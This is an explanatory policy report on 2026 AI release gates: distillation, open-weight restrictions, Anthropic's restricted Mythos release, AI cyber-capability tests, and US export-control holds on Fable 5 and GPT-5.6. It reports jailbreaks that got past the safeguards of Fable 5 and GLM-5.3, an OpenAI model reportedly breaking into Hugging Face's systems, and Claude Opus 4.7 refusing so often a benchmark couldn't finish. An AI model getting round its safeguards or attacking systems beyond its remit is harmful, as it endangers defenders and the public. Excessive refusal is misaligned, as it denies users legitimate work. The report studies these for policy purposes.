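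Moonshot's main defence, as reported by the blogger ignacyr in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, is that 37 days was too short a time to train a state-of-the-art model on Fable's outputs. Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. A last round of training could fit into a few weeks, so Moonshot may have used some of Fable's answers, but hardly enough to account for most of what K3 can do. The short interval doesn't rule out distillation from older models, though. The advisory dates Moonshot's campaign against Claude and GPT models to mid-2025, a year before K3 came out.

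The Chinese embassy in Washington called the July accusations "entirely unfounded". At private talks in Chengdu that month, however, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. In their advisory, the agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". A centre at Fudan University saw the April memorandum as the start of a new round of American technology controls, driven by unease about China's progress.

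Chinese officials are right that distillation is standard. American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how some also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used Moonshot's K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but using fraudulent accounts or breaking contracts to do it may be.

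An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits K3 better. Moonshot very probably trained the model partly on Claude's answers, and this probably saved it time, but querying Claude could not have supplied the design of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model or the chips to train it on. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants a crackdown, thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead of it.

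Whether a release gate could have delayed K3 depends on which models Moonshot learned from. If Fable 5 contributed little, Anthropic could have held it back without delaying K3 much. To keep Moonshot from learning from any American model, a gate would also have had to hold back the earlier Claude and GPT models for about a year, a great loss to everyone who used them.

### Why distillation is hard to block

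A developer can ban the accounts it catches, but distillers have plenty of others. Lawfare describes a market of intermediaries who sell Chinese users access to American models. They forge identity documents, and if that fails, they may travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the checks in person. Services known as "transfer stations" relay requests and hide their origin. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists also pay for this access, so the market would exist even if no AI company wanted to distil the models.

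The agencies' advisory suggests giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. This could spoil a training set, but The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Companies could catch more distillers if they shared information about suspicious accounts. According to Just Security, they have shared little so far, partly because they are unsure what antitrust law allows, and the government should clarify this.

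The other approach is to punish the companies that benefit. In April a US House committee advanced a bill that would require the government to publish a list of distillers and would let the president freeze their American assets. Sanctions could deter a company that sells abroad, though they would not recover any data. Sanctions would also affect American firms that host Moonshot's models or have built products on them.

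Theft of the weights would be much worse for a leader than distillation. A thief gets the whole model, including whatever the developer kept from users, and has no training to pay for. The lead in that model disappears as soon as the thief can run it. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Spies would have no reason to reveal the theft, so a government might go on enforcing a gate on a model that its rival already had. In a related case, American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies.

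### The dispute over restricting open weights

Four days after K3's launch, the Trump administration was reported to be reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon said he was considering sanctions against Moonshot. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). The letter, which didn't mention China, urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

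None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and others host these models or build products with them. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which do sell closed models, signed later. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) noted that Anthropic was not among them.

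Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones were "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that a ban on open weights would do nothing to prevent this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army. His second fear is that criminals or terrorists will misuse a powerful model. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because those businesses aren't the ones planning attacks. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

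The disagreement is over how dangerous a model must be before its developer is forbidden to publish its weights, and who should decide. Almost nobody in this argument wanted to ban open weights as such. McGuire said the same was true in Washington, where the discussion was about Chinese models, most of which happen to have open weights.

On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect. One good example is Hugging Face, which hosts open models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break into its systems in July. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI considers such claims overstated, because a hospital can't change its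 tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can.

SaferAI's own tests support both sides. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, which makes it helpful to criminals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark, and a model that refuses that often is useless to a hospital's security staff unless the developer gives them special access.

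Whether open models help attackers or defenders more probably depends on the capability. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, although its customers may take much longer to install the fix. Amodei expects biology to be far worse for defenders, because an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly with ordinary materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. The argument that open models help defenders is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, and one rule for all open models would ignore that difference.

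Open models lower prices, though K3 does so less than most. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Anyone can download K3 for free, but the hardware to run it well costs $4 million to $6 million per rack, according to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. By 27 July, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. The licence also requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which leaves less room for hosts to undercut Moonshot.

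The signatories also say that open weights keep a few companies from controlling AI, and Amodei partly agrees. McGuire sees copying as a danger to competition, because American companies may no longer be able to justify spending billions to train frontier models if Chinese companies can copy them for almost nothing. That could happen, but there was little sign of it in July 2026, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, was planning to invest up to $205 billion that year.

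Businesses' dependence on AI suppliers is a reason both for and against restricting open models. Nobody can cut a business off from a model it has downloaded, but much of this independence currently depends on Chinese companies. DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work, and the programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent. Moonshot could stop publishing new models at any time. Restricting American open models would increase this reliance on China, while banning Chinese models would end it but harm the firms that have already built on them.

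Compulsory testing is the most promising compromise, because the letter also asks for protections tied to demonstrated harms. But the same test would restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model is good at designing viruses, its developer can still release it behind a filter. Users could remove the filter from an open model, so a developer whose open model failed the test might be unable to publish the weights at all. Amodei mentions research on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer to release.

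### What a national gate can do about foreign weights

The United States could require Moonshot to pass a safety test before selling K3 to American customers, or forbid American cloud companies from hosting the model. It could also order Hugging Face, an American company, to take the weights down, and sanction Moonshot. Together, these measures would keep most law-abiding businesses from using K3.

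But none of this would affect Chinese servers or copies people downloaded after 27 July, and a rule against using K3 won't deter a criminal who wants it for an attack. Clark points out that most ideas for AI safety policy assume a small number of providers that a government can regulate, an assumption that open models as strong as K3 undermine.

K3's size gives governments some leverage to limit criminal use for now. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, and few criminals own that many. Most would have to rent them, so a government could require its cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Criminals could still rent from foreign cloud companies, and the leverage won't last, because anyone with K3's weights can use it to train a smaller model that needs fewer chips.

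A gate that covers only American developers could also lead people who want open weights to switch to Chinese models. The letter similarly says that restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to work. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible, because China would suffer from them too. In the summer of 2026, neither China nor the United States was close to this. According to Graham Webster of Stanford University, China's rules dealt more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open-weight models, even American ones.

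## Claude Mythos: a restricted release and its open-weight match

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them search their own code for flaws before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. No law or order required any of this, so Glasswing shows what a company can achieve with a voluntary release gate.

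On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also explained that the public would have to wait because neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. A week later the company released Mythos 5 to approved users and Fable 5 to everyone, with new safeguards. A week is a short time to solve such a problem, which raises the question of how firm the condition had been. But Fable 5's filters still kept Mythos's hacking ability from the public.

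### How soon others reached the same level

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes close to an early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's tests | About 3 weeks |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 2 months |
| By mid-July | OpenAI has GPT-5.6 Sol, another large jump in hacking ability | About 3 months |
| Late August | Z.ai is due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests | Under 5 months |
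| 24 October | Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service | 6½ months |
| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 7 months |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

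That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities. But the Glasswing partners already had the newer version from 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

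Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, put the partners' version of Claude Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). GPT-5.5 was therefore perhaps four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos, though the intervals overlap.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* shows that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also far above the earlier trend. This gave attackers little help, because both companies limited hacking ability at this level to users they had approved. So a rival that keeps its model closed can end the leader's technological lead without ending the defenders' head start.

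Open-weight models were a bigger threat to that head start. On 14 August Z.ai, an open-weight developer in China, said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime it would strengthen the model's safeguards and give selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gate was much like Anthropic's but far shorter.

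Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in Anthropic's tests the model built working exploits, which turn a software flaw into an attack, in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

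By Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at hacking, so the restriction kept this level of ability out of open weights for less than five months. But Epoch AI estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months, which would put GLM-5.3 level only with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. If GLM-5.3 doesn't count as a match, the restriction kept this ability out of open weights for about seven months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro.

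### AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with better defences than its old ones. Faisal (2026) describes the set-up in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Both models used the same hacking tools and had no internet connection. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot sells it.

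| Range | Defences and starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine, weak login methods disabled, signed network traffic; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 complete attacks; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and accounts with reduced privileges; the model starts outside with no password and one vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10; step 21 of 23 at best |
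| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The difference between three successes and two is not meaningful with so few attempts. The true success rate on Doing Life could be from about 7 to 65% for Kimi and from 3 to 56% for Mythos 5. The data support AISI's conclusion that the two are comparable, but nothing stronger, and a modest advantage for either model remains possible.

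Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, so AISI didn't have to trick or modify it. Martin reports that each successful attack cost about $42. AISI gave no such figure for Mythos. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs, and if those cost as much as successful ones, a complete attack would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, which is still very little.

Like The Last Ones, the new networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had deliberately left a way through both Doing Life networks, and none of the three new networks used cloud services, which most companies now depend on. The results therefore show that Kimi can break into a small network with ordinary protection when nobody is actively defending it. The Zero Energy results suggest that careful security still stopped both models.

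AISI didn't test exploit development, the skill in which Mythos Preview had made its clearest advance. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports, citing Moonshot's launch post, that the company deliberately weakened Kimi's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. Kimi may therefore be worse than Mythos 5 at the skill that most worried Anthropic. Any such gap may not last, because anyone with the weights can try to train the ability back in.

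By the time AISI published the comparison, closed models had advanced further, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of that severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

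Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says defenders finally have a chance to win. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and big improvements in how Mozilla's engineers directed models and filtered their results.

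Fixing went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects itself and published these figures in May:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
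| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainers then have to design a patch. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected many more patches within its usual 90-day disclosure period.

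Progress was still slow after almost five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, fewer than a tenth of which had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, or 1.6% of the findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but the counts come from Anthropic's records.

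The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and objecting that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the results. The secrecy is partly unavoidable, because publishing details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Schneier is right that hardly any of the open-source flaws had patches, but that count leaves out fixes that companies such as Mozilla made to their own code.

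### Whether the head start was worth having

Epoch AI agrees that Mythos Preview was a big advance in writing exploits but doubts that it was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The model may account for only part of this rise, because Anthropic's free credits also funded a lot of searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

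The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws without Mythos, using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Most were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers to do it. Many defenders were evidently short of people to check and repair flaws, and access to Mythos wouldn't have changed that.

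The case for the restriction is stronger if older models were already good at finding flaws. Defenders outside Glasswing then lost little, while attackers lost access to a model that was much better at writing exploits. Exploits are useful to defenders too, because a working one proves that a flaw is real and saves them from having to check, but attackers can't do without them.

The first argument against the restriction is that few organisations had access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had chosen about 200. An American export-control order that month then barred foreign nationals from using Mythos. One partner, a bank, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This had nothing to do with securing software that everyone shares, and the bank's competitors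 outside the programme had no such help.

Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, every user who installs the update benefits, with or without access to Mythos. This answers the objection well for browsers and operating systems, but poorly for a hospital running old or custom-built software that no partner maintains.

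Even for Firefox, a fix protects users only once they have it. Mozilla publishes changes to its code before it ships them, and an attacker can study them in the meantime. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. In October, Epoch AI published a similar result for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model's attacks worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

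The cost of about $1,000 per attack leaves out preparation and early tests, which brought the researchers' spending on Firefox to over $100,000. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. Both browsers now ship updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. Glasswing's fixes still have value, because an unfixed flaw stays open to anyone who finds it. But the result means that a head start in finding flaws is worth much less to a company that takes months to deliver its patches.

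There is little evidence so far about what happened after the head start ended. Blanco, citing Nathan Lambert, reports that as of early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks could also mean that the head start worked, or that investigators have not had enough time to discover an attack and trace it to the model.

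The restriction seems to have been worth it for big software makers that could repair their own code quickly. The open-source projects received a long list of flaws but had too few people to fix them. Anthropic recognised this by June, when it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. If it had paid for more of that work from April, the restriction would probably have protected more people in the same few months.

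### Whether limited access also slowed copying

If developers needed Mythos's outputs to match it, restricting access should have lengthened the lag. The Decoder used similar reasoning in July to explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed at about five months. That lag is within the 4 to 7 months AISI had measured for models released without such restrictions, such as Claude Opus 4.5, even though Mythos Preview had been an unusually large jump. Epoch AI put Mythos 7 months ahead of schedule, so at their earlier pace open-weight developers would have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up, the usual 4 to 7 plus those 7. Kimi took about seven months from the launch of Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because Kimi's match is on AISI's ranges and Epoch AI's figure is mostly about exploits.

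Z.ai and Moonshot could improve their models without relying on Anthropic. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, and Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning than K3. A program can often check whether an attack worked, so a model can learn from its own attempts. The restriction may still have delayed these developers by a few weeks by denying them good examples to start from, but the lag estimates are too rough to show a difference that small.

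Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months of 2 June. Z.ai came close in under three months and Moonshot caught up in about five, at least on simulated networks. A company planning a similar programme should probably allow for less time than it forecasts.

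## The US government's hold on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. In June 2026 the US government overrode the company's decisions about its next two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models, so the government used export controls on Anthropic and, two weeks later, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The hold on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and the hold on GPT-5.6 lasted 13.

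### The order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI security in front of technology executives on 21 May, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS quotes him saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the first version proposed a 90-day government review and the final one allowed 30 days.

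On 2 June, Trump signed the final version of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and choose those partners with officials.

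The section that sets this up also says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But that disclaimer applies only to that section. The order leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### From the shutdown to the release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government and others, and a person close to the company said officials had approved the release, according to teiss. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

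At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

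The company and officials talked almost daily. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged all models by the same standard, and whether unrestricted open-weight models could do the same things.

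On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

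Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Spencer Fane lists the three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Commerce may impose the licence requirement again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. The detailed terms are secret, and Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for a new ban and gives Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

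Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a newly trained filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with computing power for government tests. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The proposed scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

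### How an export control became a shutdown

Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that BIS, which runs the chip controls, can send a single company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. When applied to a model, such a letter works as a release gate because the developer can't serve the users covered by the letter until the government agrees.

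Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get it. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

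It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model over the internet, without giving them its weights, counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

Commerce could reply that access is all a foreign company needs to distil a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein's better argument for Commerce is that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.

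The order led Anthropic to shut off access for everyone because, it said, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The ban covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that even checking every account holder would have missed people, because businesses build models into their own tools and pass on requests from staff and customers whom the developer never sees.

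With more notice, Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving organisations that knew who their users were. The government went back to this approach on 26 June, when it approved whole organisations and stopped asking about the nationality of their employees.

The order also went further than an ordinary release gate, which leaves a developer free to use its own model. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't legally use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, in the long run, make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

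### The security reason and the suspicion of politics

Lutnick said the reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that Amazon's jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Bove, citing Politico, also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable.

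Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the jailbreak was. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later repeated the test, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

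If those tests are right, everything the shutdown denied attackers was available elsewhere. The tests are Anthropic's own, but the company also says researchers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

The government's best defence is that on 12 June it couldn't know whether the jailbreak would stay narrow. A broader one would have given the public Mythos 5's hacking abilities, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to release. Developers can also restore access to a closed model after a few days. These points justify a short pause while experts check the jailbreak, but it is less clear that they justify 18 days.

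Many people suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is fighting in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security, but called it "simply cartoonish" either way (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

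Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, a government will eventually believe it. Revenge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors and the government soon restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. But the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch and gave Anthropic an order after its launch, and bad relations may well account for some of that difference.

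### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government has asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

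The GPT‑5.6 preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI agreed to the limit as a short-term step but objected to making it "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

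CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI permission to release it, and the company released the model to the public two days later. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

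### Customers and rivals during the hold

Anthropic's customers had to find every tool that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and switch it to another model. Greenberg Traurig warned that some systems automatically adopt a developer's newest model, so a business could be using Fable without choosing it. Switching to Opus 4.8 kept services running, but a company might first have to check its contracts and repeat its tests.

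Customers' contracts often didn't help. Spencer Fane observes that providers usually give credits for outages shorter than 18 days, while customers can cancel only after longer ones. It now advises customers to make sure they can switch to another model. If many do so, American developers will find it harder to keep their customers, and open-weight models, which no government can switch off, will become more attractive.

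Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Foreign allies also lost access to Mythos, including those that had used it to strengthen their defences.

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest American rival and the company best placed to overtake it, gained little from the government's shutdown of Fable 5. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, when Fable 5 was still unavailable. The government's request delayed that launch until 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 returned.

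Moonshot was under no such restriction and launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, five weeks after the first order. K3 ranked third in the world that month. If the government had still been holding both American models on the day of the launch, K3 might have been the strongest model anyone could buy.

### How much of a lead a hold uses up

AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking gives a rough measure of what these holds cost. At an average of 30.4 days a month, the lag is 122 to 213 days. The share of the lead that a hold uses up is

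share = days held / days of lag.

| Hold | Days | Share of a 7-month lag | Share of a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's limited preview | 13 | 6% | 11% |
| The export controls on Fable 5 | 18 | 8% | 15% |
| The longest review under the June order | 30 | 14% | 25% |
| That review, then a preview as long as GPT-5.6's | 43 | 20% | 35% |
| The 90-day review first proposed | 90 | 42% | 74% |

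The fourth row matters because the order's 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer.

A gate would erase the whole lead if it lasted four months on the shorter estimate of the lag, or seven months on the longer one. The 2026 holds were far shorter than that. The 90-day review would have left the leader only about a month ahead on the shorter estimate, so Trump's worry about the first draft had some basis.

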